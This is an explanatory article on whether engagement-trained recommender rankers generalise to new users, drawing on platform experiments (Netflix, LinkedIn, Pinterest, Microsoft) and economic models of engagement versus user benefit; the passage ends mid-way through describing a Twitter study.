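# Do recommender systems generalise to new users? How engagement metrics change the behaviour they measure

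## How a ranker learns from its users, and what generalising to new ones means

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each person from a large stock of posts, videos, products or accounts, and puts them in order. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that Amazon ran the first widely known one on the web in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, and Facebook's 2010 feed still used a formula that engineers had written by hand. The core of such a system today is a ranker, a model that learns from existing users' recorded actions how to score items for each person. Those actions, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent watching, are called engagement.

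Every platform also has to serve people whose behaviour it has never recorded. A ranker generalises to them if what it learned from one group's behaviour holds for people outside that group, which depends on how it gets its scores.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

*Better Feeds* (2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report by academics and industry veterans, lists four steps that most large platforms take to build a feed. First, moderation removes items that break the rules. A fast, rough process then picks candidates from what can be billions of items. Next, the ranker scores each candidate. Finally, the platform reorders some of them so that one author or one kind of post doesn't fill the screen.

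X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, and the notes to the May 2026 release explain the scoring. The model takes in what a user has recently liked, replied to and shared. For each candidate post it outputs fifteen probabilities: that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, mute its author, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

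score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The posts with the highest totals go to the top. *Facebook Reels AI system*, Meta's public account of how it orders short videos, describes a similar system that uses other predictions, including how long a person will watch, whether they will finish, and whether they will hide the video.

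Suppose a friend's photo of a repaired bicycle and an argument about parking charges are the two candidates for the top place in one person's feed. All the numbers here are invented. A like has a weight of 1 and a hide −10.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a hide | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
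| Parking argument | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With a reply weight of 5, the photo scores 0.20 + (5 × 0.02) − (10 × 0.01) = 0.20 and the argument scores 0.05 + (5 × 0.08) − (10 × 0.03) = 0.15, so the photo ranks first. Doubling the reply weight to 10 puts the argument first, with 0.55 to the photo's 0.30. The order changes once the weight passes about 5.8, even though the person, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

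The ranker learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights and often change them. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the code Twitter first released in 2023 left out the weights, because the company kept them separately for frequent adjustment. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of a later version of X's code, puts a like at 0.5, a reply at 5 and a report at −234. The report weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is normally tiny. The sum doesn't count past likes or reports, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

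### Where the training data come from

Engineers fit the model to logs, which record the posts the platform showed each person and what the person then did. Narayanan explains that the model predicts how a person will respond to a post from how similar people responded to similar posts. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, says that the best predictors are often just historical rates: how often this user has engaged with similar posts, and how often other people have engaged with this one.

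The log records only the posts that the system showed. An earlier version of the ranker chose those posts, and its successor learns from people's reactions to them. Cunningham describes one way this can mislead. Suppose that quality and engagement are unrelated across all available posts, and that the platform marks down posts of poor quality. A poor post then reaches users only if it is exceptionally engaging, while a good one can reach them with ordinary engagement. In the log, the engaging posts will therefore tend to be the poor ones, though no such link exists in the full pool. Position on the screen also distorts the log, since people pay more attention to posts near the top.

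Some people also contribute far more data than others. Someone who has just signed up has left no data points, while someone who has spent an hour a day on TikTok for four years has left more than half a million, by Narayanan's estimate. *Trinity* (2026), which describes a Microsoft system for new and inactive users, reports that the long histories of active people dominate training, so the model fits their habits and does worse for everyone else. People who tried the feed, disliked it and left presumably contribute little data too. A better algorithm may not help much with any of this. Narayanan expects two different algorithms trained on the same data to behave far more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data.

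### Ranking for a person with no history

Cold start is engineers' term for ranking with almost no recorded history of the user or the item. A new user's phone still provides its language, country and make, and often a rough location. TikTok (2023) invites new users to pick interests such as pets or travel, and shows a general feed of popular videos to those who skip the question. It then starts personalising the feed from their first few likes, comments and replays. TikTok gives little weight to language, country and device because people do not choose them to express a taste.

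Companies rely much more on such traits when they have no other information about a user. Airbnb gets many anonymous visitors from advertisements and search engines, and *Proximity Features* (2026) explains how it ranks homes for them by what nearby users have browsed and booked. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes a method for newly activated viewing devices, which sorts established devices into demographic groups, averages the learned profiles within each group, and gives each new device its group's average. X's code has a more drastic option for brand-new viewers, which is off by default according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. It would multiply the scores of posts from accounts they do not follow by 0.00001, leaving them with little except posts from accounts they follow.

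Apart from X's switch and TikTok's list of interests, these methods use other people's behaviour as a substitute for the newcomer's. This is a sensible first guess, and Narayanan says that demographic traits quickly lose their importance once a person starts to build up a history of actions. But the first of those actions are responses to a feed that the guess produced.

### What the score is supposed to stand for

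The weighted sum is the ranker's objective, meaning the quantity that its builders train or tune it to raise. Nobody wants that number for its own sake. Executives care most about long-run retention, that is, whether people are still using the platform months later, and Cunningham says that teams get engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. What matters to the user is something else again. User value means how good the outcome is for the user on reflection; the Knight-Georgetown Institute speaks of people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". No log has a column for that. A measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure directly is a proxy, and platforms use engagement as a proxy for retention and, more or less explicitly, for user value. (A proxy may also come loose from its goal once someone starts to maximise it, a tendency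 known as Goodhart's law.)

Generalising to new users can therefore mean two things. The prediction carries over if the ranker predicts new users' actions about as well as existing users' actions. The objective carries over if raising the score benefits new users as much as the company believed it benefited existing ones.

YouTube's early ranker shows that a model can correctly predict what a new user will do and still have the wrong objective. Before 2012 the company ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, spread across the site. Someone opening YouTube for the first time in 2011 might have clicked on a lurid thumbnail, just as the model predicted from the behaviour of thousands of others. They might then have returned to the list ten seconds later, having got nothing from the video. A more accurate model would only have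 found the thumbnails they could resist least. In 2012 YouTube switched to watch time. Cunningham reports that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term, which suggests that clicks had been a poor guide even to the company's own interests.

The clickbait problem affected established viewers as well as new ones, because the company wrongly assumed for both that more clicks meant happier viewers. The problem was also hard to detect from inside the company, because a failed prediction appears in the log as an expected click that never came, while the log can look excellent even when the objective is wrong.

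### Three kinds of newcomer

A new user has no history on the platform, so the obvious difficulty is cold start. Her tastes were formed outside the platform.

A newly exposed user is just starting to use the ranked feed but may have had an account for years. He has followed people, posted and replied, but has read his feed in chronological order. The ranker has plenty of data about him, so prediction may be easy. He is useful to researchers because they can compare his behaviour before and after he starts using the ranked feed. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X on the effects of turning on the "For You" feed.

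The mix of users can also change after a company chooses its weights, for example when a platform opens in another country or when teenagers leave and their parents join. Weights that made the original users better off on average can then make the later population worse off, even if nobody's tastes have changed and the model predicts every individual perfectly. Suppose new weights make heavy users better off by 2 points on some scale of user value and light users worse off by 1. If 80% of users are heavy users, the average gain is (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 1) = 1.4. If that share later drops to 30%, the same weights produce an average loss, since (0.3 × 2) − (0.7 × 1) = −0.1.

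### Testing on people the model has never seen

Researchers without access to a live platform test rankers offline, on old logs. Usually they hide some of each user's actions, train the model on the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. Every user in the test is then also in the training data. *Modeling Online Behavior in Recommender Systems* (2020) uses the standard name for this, weak generalisation. To test strong generalisation, researchers split the users instead of the actions, so that no one in the test set has contributed to training. The model still needs some information about each new user. In *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), for example, it receives 80% of a held-out user's actions as input and predicts the other 20%. Some models cannot be tested this way, because they store a learned profile for each known user and have no output for anyone else.

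Schnabel (2022), in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, argues for testing recommender systems on users who were held out of training entirely. In the five public ratings datasets he examined, new users arrived on roughly 94% of days or more, from about four a day in a small film dataset to more than 700 a day in one from Amazon. Yet he wrote that the overwhelming majority of recommender systems are tested on the same users and items they were trained on. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 517 papers and still describe testing on known users as the dominant setting. Many researchers even delete users from the test data if they weren't in the training data.

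Studies that held out whole users from training have produced conflicting results. *INTENT* (2026) tested SASRec, a model that uses a person's last fifty events to rank what might come next. In the period after the training data ended, its scores for new users were within 4% of its scores for known ones on every dataset. The passage of time had a much larger effect, with scores falling by between 25% and 68% from the training period to the later one. *HORIZON* (2026) reports a significant drop for all its methods when the test users were absent from training. It also tested SASRec, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement, but differences in the data or the details of the comparison might. At the least, *INTENT* shows that a model can rank nearly as well for people it was not trained on, provided that they have some history for it to use.

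That proviso limits what any such test can establish. A held-out user is new to the model, but she has already been using the platform, often with an earlier ranker choosing what she saw. The researcher also gives the model most of her history before the test begins, so the test is a poor imitation of someone's first use of the app. Because the model is scored on predicting a logged action, a good score is evidence that its predictions carry over to held-out users, but it does not test the objective itself. Mancino and colleagues note that offline tests neglect the effect of recommendations on what users do later.

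### The question and the rival answers

Suppose a ranker has learned from the logs of people who already use a feed, and its builders chose its weights believing that a higher score was good for those people. When someone who is not in the logs starts to see the feed, whether the ranker generalises to her involves two questions. The first is whether its predicted probabilities match what she does. The second is whether a higher score leaves her better off, by her own considered judgement, to the degree that the builders believed it did for the existing users.

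People who think tastes are stable and widely shared expect the answer to both questions to be yes, given enough data. Critics of engagement metrics reply that engagement never measured what people want, so the objective fails new users for the same reason it fails everyone else. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "value capture", in which a simple external score replaces a person's richer values. His idea suggests that visible counts of likes and followers change what people want after they join. Some researchers also suspect that the ranker itself changes its users. If so, its predictions about a new user could come true because the feed has made her easier to predict.

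## The view that tastes are stable and new users share them

Engineers who build rankers expect them to work on new users because tastes follow recurring patterns. Someone who watches one dating show will probably watch another, and that should be as true of next year's subscribers as of last year's. The ranker then only has to match a new user to patterns it has already learned, rather than learn her tastes from scratch, and a handful of her actions may be enough for that.

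### How a few actions place a newcomer

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) explain how this can work. They fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American Netflix subscribers, who could choose from some 7,000 titles. The subscribers' tastes can be written as a table with a row for each person, a column for each title, and cells for how much each person would like each title. The data leave almost all the cells blank. The researchers assume that the table is "low-rank", meaning that a short list of numbers for each title and an equally short list for each person are enough to fill it in.

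The model learns each title's list of numbers from records of who watched what, and no one specifies what the numbers stand for. Titles with similar audiences end up with similar lists. On a scale from −1 to 1, *Despicable Me 4* has a similarity of 0.73 to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and −0.53 to *A Man in Full*, an adult drama.

The model does not store a list for each person. It computes one from the titles she has watched, using the same rules for everybody, so it can place a stranger as soon as she has watched something. The appeal of a title to her on a given day is then:

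appeal = (her numbers × the title's numbers, added up) + (a bonus if Netflix recommends the title) + chance

Suppose each title has two numbers, which happen to track romance and action. (The figures are invented, and a plain average stands in for the neural network Netflix uses to combine titles.) A new subscriber watches a dating show at (0.9, 0.1) and a wedding series at (0.7, 0.1), so her average is (0.8, 0.1). Leaving out the bonus and chance, a second dating show at (0.9, 0.0) scores 0.72 for her and a heist film at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.17. Then she watches a car-chase film at (0.2, 1.0). Her average moves to (0.6, 0.4), and the scores become 0.54 and 0.42. That one film closed most of the gap between the scores, but it would barely have changed the average of a subscriber who had already watched two hundred titles. The ranker can therefore adapt quickly to a new subscriber, but one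 untypical evening can also skew her recommendations.

To measure how much this matching affects engagement, the researchers simulated Netflix with simpler recommender systems. They defined engagement as the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. It would fall by 4% under matrix factorization, the method Netflix used a decade ago, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% if the recommendations were random. The 12% roughly measures how much engagement depends on knowing a person's history, at least for the active subscribers in the data. The researchers also checked their model against a real experiment, in which Netflix made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so for eight groups of about a million people each. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

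A new user has no history to combine, but she may have filled in a profile. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn uses profiles. Meta's LLaMA 3 language model converts a member's job history, skills and headline, along with any posts she has responded to, into a list of numbers, and does the same for every post. Training moves each member's list closer to those of posts she responded to and further from those of posts she scrolled past. The system then fetches the posts whose lists are nearest to hers. It takes in a new profile within a minute. Before training on LinkedIn's data, the language model recovered 24% of the posts that LinkedIn's own ranker would have put at the top, compared with 7% for random choice. Training raised the figure to 42%.

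### Results from live systems

If new users share existing users' tastes, better methods of matching people to those tastes should help most when the system has little history for them. LinkedIn's results fit this. In an A/B test, which compares randomly assigned groups of users over the same period, the new system raised the number of members who interacted with the feed each day by 0.2%. Among members with few connections and few posts to choose from, daily interactions rose by 1.17% and daily active users by 0.23%.

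Tencent got a similar result on one of its content platforms. *TGR* (2026) reports that a new system raised the company's overall measure of effective consumption by 1.75%, and raised the rate at which new users' impressions led to conversions by 13.09%. The gap between these gains is weak evidence because the measures differ, but an offline test that used one measure for everybody also found the largest gain among cold-start users. Tastes also seem to carry across formats. *Bridging Short Videos and Live Streams* (2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou used people's short-video histories to recommend live streams. Predictions improved more for people who had not responded to a live stream in the past six days than for those who had.

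The pattern was the opposite at Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform. Its engineers recycled products that the ranker had scored highly for a user in the past 30 days but that the user had never been shown. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that the share of new categories people discovered rose by 8.91 percentage points for the most active users and barely changed for the least active (−0.03 points). A method that relies on a user's own past traffic can do little for someone who has hardly any. The methods that helped newcomers all drew on other people, another format or a written profile.

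Microsoft faced a harder problem when it gave its MSN portal a new layout built around its Copilot assistant. Much of the content stayed the same, but most users of the new page had little history there. *Trinity* measures how well a model separates items that people click from items they ignore, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Two established models scored about 0.84 on the old page but only 0.56 and 0.58 on the new one, where they predicted roughly eight times as many clicks as people made. This counts against the view that stable tastes are enough, because a change of page design made the predictions much less accurate.

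The engineers recovered much of the loss. They gave the model counts of how often each person had viewed and clicked each type of card, such as weather or video, over the past hour, day, week and month and across both layouts. This put the data for active and inactive people in the same form. The engineers also kept the previous day's model whenever a newly trained one didn't rank better or its forecasts of total clicks were noticeably worse. The resulting system scored 0.73 on the new page, compared with 0.54 without the daily check, and overestimated total clicks by about 5%.

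Microsoft then tested Trinity on real users from 19 to 23 August 2025. Time spent rose by 5.61% compared with the existing system, and the number of people who interacted each day rose by 3.04%. *Trinity* gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. If the groups were large, as they probably were on a site with a billion users, the test is good evidence that people did more with the page on those five days. But the test ran only from Tuesday to Saturday, less than a full week, and some of the extra time could have come from curiosity about a changed page. It was also too short to show whether the same people were still visiting in October.

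Pinterest has run longer tests. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a test of a ranker trained to predict which images people would come back to. It ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million people in each group. The number of active users rose by 0.10%. Return clicks within seven days rose by more than return clicks on the same day, and a five-day test would have missed part of the seven-day effect.

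Pinterest's work on cold start mostly concerns new images, which it calls Pins. In *Warmer for Less*, Ebrahimi, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) found that the ranker relied heavily on each Pin's past engagement. Even among Pins that people later clicked or saved, it had scored new ones 8–14% lower than established ones. The engineers connected each Pin's content more directly to the final score, penalised the model for any gap between its average scores for new and old Pins, and trained it on blends of real examples as well as the originals. In a test with about 12 million people per group, clicks and saves on Pins less than 28 days old rose by nearly 10%, while overall engagement barely changed.

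Cold-start users gained much less. The penalty, the most effective of the three changes, raised their number of visits with at least one click, save or similar action by 0.23%. Pinterest counts anyone active on only a few of the last 28 days as a cold-start user, so the group includes people who joined years ago and seldom visit.

### From popular titles to better matches

When a ranker has little information about a user, the safe choice is to recommend something popular. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, argue that better ranking moves people from these default recommendations to titles that suit them. In their model, each subscriber has one title that suits her best. The system identifies it with some probability and otherwise recommends a hit. Suppose 40 of 100 subscribers would each be happiest with a moderately popular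 title, and the system identifies that title for a quarter of them. Ten get their best match and thirty get a hit. If a better ranker identifies the right title for 35% of them, four more people get their best match.

The researchers tested the idea on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for one group and gave the other every improvement it released in that time. In the group with the improved system, recommendations and plays both shifted away from the top 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, while the share going to the least popular half hardly changed. A standard index of concentration, the sum of the titles' squared shares, was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays. This group also watched 0.37% more hours and played something on 0.21% more days, and these gains held steady or grew during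 the test.

Those numbers are small, but they come from two months of routine updates to a system that engineers had already been refining for two decades. They are also evidence against the suspicion that rankers increase viewing only by promoting the same hits to everyone, since we wouldn't then expect a better ranker to spread people's viewing more widely.

The popular default in the Netflix model comes from a shortage of data about titles, and the main results do not separate new subscribers from old ones. The same explanation could plausibly apply to newcomers, because the evidence about a person without a history is also weak. TikTok's starter feed of popular videos fits this pattern. If the explanation holds, a new user's recommendations should move from hits to things that fit her as her history grows.

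### What happens without the ranking

The engineers' best argument for engagement as the objective is that people come back. They argue that a person may click on things she regrets, but is unlikely to return for months to a feed that gives her nothing. Cunningham reports that in companies' experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9% higher long-term daily use than people with unranked feeds, and spend 10–99% more time.

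Two of his examples also show how much the length of a test can matter. In 2018 Facebook removed most of the ranking for some users. After ten days their time on the site was down by 3% and still falling. In 2020 Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months, and time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the first kept a few of the old ranking rules, but stopping after ten days would probably have led to an underestimate of the loss.

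Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave a larger figure in September 2026, when Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. He told journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said this happens because such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

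Constantin points out that a fall in engagement is no argument against a bill whose drafters regard time on the platform as the harm. She takes the point about brands more seriously, but adds that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. The drop in satisfaction is harder to dismiss, since satisfaction scores measure value to users more closely than counts of likes do. Even so, people who switch to a chronological feed are losing a service they are used to. They may have followed hundreds of accounts without much care, relying on the ranker to sort out the posts.

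A new user follows almost nobody, so a chronological feed would give her very little to read, and ranked suggestions may well be more useful to her than to an established user. That is a reason to show her posts from outside her network, but a company could choose those posts using many different objectives.

### When good offline scores mislead

Most of the evidence that rankers predict well comes from logs that earlier rankers helped produce. LinkedIn's offline test is an extreme case because it scored the new retrieval method higher for choosing posts the existing ranker preferred, so a method that found better posts than the ranker did would have scored lower.

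Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, explain how a model can learn something false from a log. Suppose a music service has mostly shown tracks with black-and-white covers to people who play nearly everything they are offered. In the log, those covers are associated with high rates of listening, although no one listens because of the cover. A model that relies on this correlation will score well on more data from the same log, but worse on tracks that the old system would never have shown to those people.

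Their remedy changes what the model gets credit for in training. Inside the model, each track has a description in numbers, and the training favours descriptions with a high value of:

(how much the description helps to predict the response, once the user is known) − λ × (how much the description reveals about the user)

A cover that only indicates who tended to see the track adds nothing to the first term and increases the second, so training removes it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and if λ is too high, the model also loses information it needs.

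The researchers first tried this on real users and videos from Kuaishou, with simulated clicks and a shortcut they had planted. On the 0.5-to-1 scale, the ordinary model scored 0.725 while the shortcut held and 0.691 once they scrambled it. The modified model scored 0.722 and 0.721. They then tested a ranker that builds personalised playlists on Spotify, with millions of listeners. The two versions performed about equally offline. Over two weeks online, the modified version increased tracks streamed by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%, all with narrow margins of error.

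The better model did not score higher offline. The improvement came from removing the old system's influence on what the model had learned, which should matter for new users too, since the old system never chose anything for them. However, Spotify did not report results for new listeners separately, and the penalty can only remove influences that the log records.

### More viewing and better viewing

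These results are fairly good evidence that prediction works for new users too. Several independent companies found that they could predict the actions of people with little history well enough to increase those actions, if they had other data to use. Company staff ran nearly all of these tests, but they had commercial reasons to get the answer right.

The case for the objective is weaker, because almost every gain is in clicks, minutes or visits. Trinity's model was trained to predict clicks and viewing time, so a rise in time spent mostly confirms that the training worked. The Netflix experiment came closer to measuring user value. With the improved system, the number of titles people watched for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter) rose by 1.3%, and the number they rated with a thumbs-up rose by 0.57%. However, both fell slightly as a share of all titles played. Aridor and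 colleagues suggest that the better system led people to try extra titles they cared less about, which lowered these shares. After adjusting for this, they could not tell whether the newly chosen titles suited people better or worse.

Zielnicki and colleagues think that higher retention should reflect some benefit to subscribers from personalisation, but they decline to estimate how much. Their model gives a recommended title a bonus, which may arise because the recommendation told the subscriber something useful about the title or just because it put the title in front of her. These explanations would have different implications for her welfare, but her plays look the same in either case. A newcomer's first plays also include that bonus, and the ranker uses them to work out her taste.

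## The view that engagement never measured what users want

Critics of engagement metrics argue that clicks and minutes were already a poor guide to what existing users wanted. They can believe this and still accept most of what engineers claim about prediction. If they are right, a ranker that accurately predicts newcomers' engagement will also fail to show them what they want, as YouTube's did when it ranked videos by clicks.

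How much this matters depends on how often people do things on a platform that they wouldn't choose on reflection, and on whether the ranker promotes those things in particular.

### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party where this goes wrong. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps without meaning to. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will put it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by how much the guest ate.

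In their model of a feed, each user has two selves. A reflective self decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self largely decides how long she stays. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can close the app only when an item has no such appeal. They count what the reflective self gets from the visit as the user's real benefit.

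A visit has four parameters. An item's average value to the reflective self while she is still interested is v, and the value to her of spending the same time elsewhere is W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness.

The visit then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, she has had enough but the impulsive self carries on, for an average of p/(1 − p) items. Each of these costs her W, since she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

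items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the first phase lasts ten items and brings a benefit of 10 × 0.5 = 5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
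| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

Viewing rises by 50% while the user's benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. The company sees a series of successful changes, and then a highly engaged user suddenly leaves.

The user would also have consumed 14 items if the platform's content had no moreishness but had held her reflective self's interest for 14 items instead of ten. Her benefit would then have been 14 × 0.5 = 7 rather than 1, but a log that records only the length of the visit would be the same in both cases. Better motives would not solve the problem, because the platform in the model already wants to make its users happy and has no advertising to sell.

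Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, which makes engagement a better guide to what users want. Suppose each item's value also rises by 0.4 × p. At p = 0.5 the user views 11 items and her benefit is 6, up from 5 at the start. Her benefit then declines, reaching zero at about p = 0.9. Engagement and benefit rise together at first, so it is too strong to say that engagement never measures what people want. But a company that tracks only engagement cannot tell when benefit has started to fall.

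The model is consistent with the engineers' argument that people wouldn't keep returning to a feed that gave them nothing, since anyone who returns is getting a benefit above zero. But in both of these examples, the content that maximises viewing reduces the benefit to exactly zero, so returning users may be getting much less than the platform could give them. Retention is probably even weaker evidence of benefit for newcomers. In the model, people can judge in advance what a visit will be worth to them, but someone in her first week has little to go on and might keep opening a feed that a more experienced user would have given up.

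### What it takes to correct a feed

A user who dislikes what a ranker has learned about her can try to teach it something else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-selves model to study how much this burdens her. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. If she lets the singer's songs play, the service will offer more of them, because they keep her listening longer. She can refuse them in the hope of getting calmer ones later, but then she gives up songs she would partly have enjoyed.

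In this version the reflective self chooses whether to start on each item and the impulsive self determines how long she continues. Refusing the tempting items pays off only if she plans far enough ahead. The number of recommendations over which she must plan has to exceed:

value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8, she must look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. This threshold rises to 10 if the singer is worth 9 and falls to 2 if the singer is worth 5. Feeds are therefore hardest to correct when they are full of things nearly as good as what she wants. Someone who doesn't look far enough ahead takes the tempting item every time, and the service never learns that she would have preferred something else.

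Other users affect whether she has to do any of this. The service first guesses what kind of listener she is from how common each kind is, then updates the guess as she responds. If people who want calm music are common enough, the service offers it from the start. The planning condition applies when her kind of listener is rare and everyone else's behaviour has made the tempting music the default. The burden therefore falls mainly on newcomers with unusual tastes, because a service can offer only the default to someone it doesn't know.

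A button for showing disinterest reduces the burden, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose that pressing it costs her 1 and that tempting songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones. The required horizon becomes:

(10 − (8 × 0.5 − 1)) / (10 − 8) = 3.5

The 0.5 is the time she spends on a calm song divided by the time she spends on a tempting one. The button helps because it lets her show her preference without refusing every tempting song. Shirali has no data from real users, and he assumes listeners already know what each kind of item is worth to them. A newcomer also has to find that out, so her task may be harder than the formula suggests.

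### Minority tastes and the first visit

Engagement can mislead even when users don't give in to temptation. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model users who always choose what they value most. On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, plus or minus some random variation. Niche items are worth a lot to a few users and −1 to everyone else, for an average of zero.

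Suppose that 100 people join and five of them are fans, to whom a niche item is worth 19. If the platform shows everyone two popular items, about 84 people will pick something. If it replaces one of the two with a niche item, people who aren't fans will pick something only 76% of the time. The platform can go back to popular items for anyone who passes over the niche one, usually after a single visit, but by then it has lost about nine picks. It gains less than one pick per visit, because the fans were already picking something most of the time. It would need about a dozen visits to recover the loss, so a company that judged the change on the first ten would reject it.

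The hundred people's total benefit, however, rises by 46%, from about 186 per visit with popular items only to about 272 once the platform has found the fans. The engagement figures hardly change, because a pick counts as one pick whether the user finds the item passable or loves it.

Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items, however much weight it gives to future visits. They compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each type and drops the niche one when a user's choices suggest she isn't a fan. If the platform gives weight only to the present visit, the second policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' benefit by 29.3%. If it gives each visit 99% of the weight of the one before, the policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises benefit by 53.4%.

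This matters most when the system has little data on a user, because its early recommendations determine whether it collects data that could reveal her tastes. A user with niche tastes who sees only popular items will pick popular items, and her log will look like that of a satisfied user with mainstream tastes. More data of the same kind will not correct the error. TikTok's starter feed of popular videos and Netflix's tendency to fall back on hits carry this risk, although both companies later personalise their recommendations.

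The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumption that niche items are worth zero on average, which means that the rarer the fans are, the more each of them must love the items. If the five fans in the example valued the items at 3 instead of 19, finding those fans would raise the total benefit by no more than 5%. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform did not know these values in advance and got similar results when fans were rare, but they still kept the average at zero. The model is a good reason to show newcomers a mixture, since the downside is so small, but we can't use it to estimate how much real platforms are losing.

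### A test on people the models had never seen

One experiment comes close to testing whether accurate prediction passes a mistaken objective on to new people. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained one set of models to predict the first rating and another to predict the second.

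They then recruited 6,488 new people, who reacted to 42 of the posts. The models used only these reactions to predict how each person would rate the other ten articles. One group got a recommendation based on predicted actual preferences, another got one based on predicted ideal preferences, and a third got an article at random. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to.

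Both kinds of personal recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The models had therefore learned something that applied to new users, and recommendations based on actual preferences were better for people than no personalisation. The two kinds of model are best compared among the 2,504 people for whom they would have recommended different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

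| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that tested the two systems on clicks would have chosen the one that left people feeling worse off. Both systems made useful predictions about new users, and the difference between them came from what each was built to predict.

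The experiment is less decisive about real feeds, because each person read only one article and the models of actual preferences learned from survey answers, whereas a commercial ranker learns from clicks. People also enjoyed the articles they actually wanted more than the ones they ideally wanted. The models of actual preferences tended to recommend a paternity scandal, while the models of ideal preferences tended to recommend personal finance tips, and it isn't obvious that someone who enjoys the scandal has made a mistake. A reader's belief that the finance tips ought to leave her better off might also be the main reason she reports that they did.

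### What people on X say they want

Studies of Twitter (now X) can show whether a deployed ranker promotes posts that people don't want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They all used the platform at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together in random order. For each post, they reported which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

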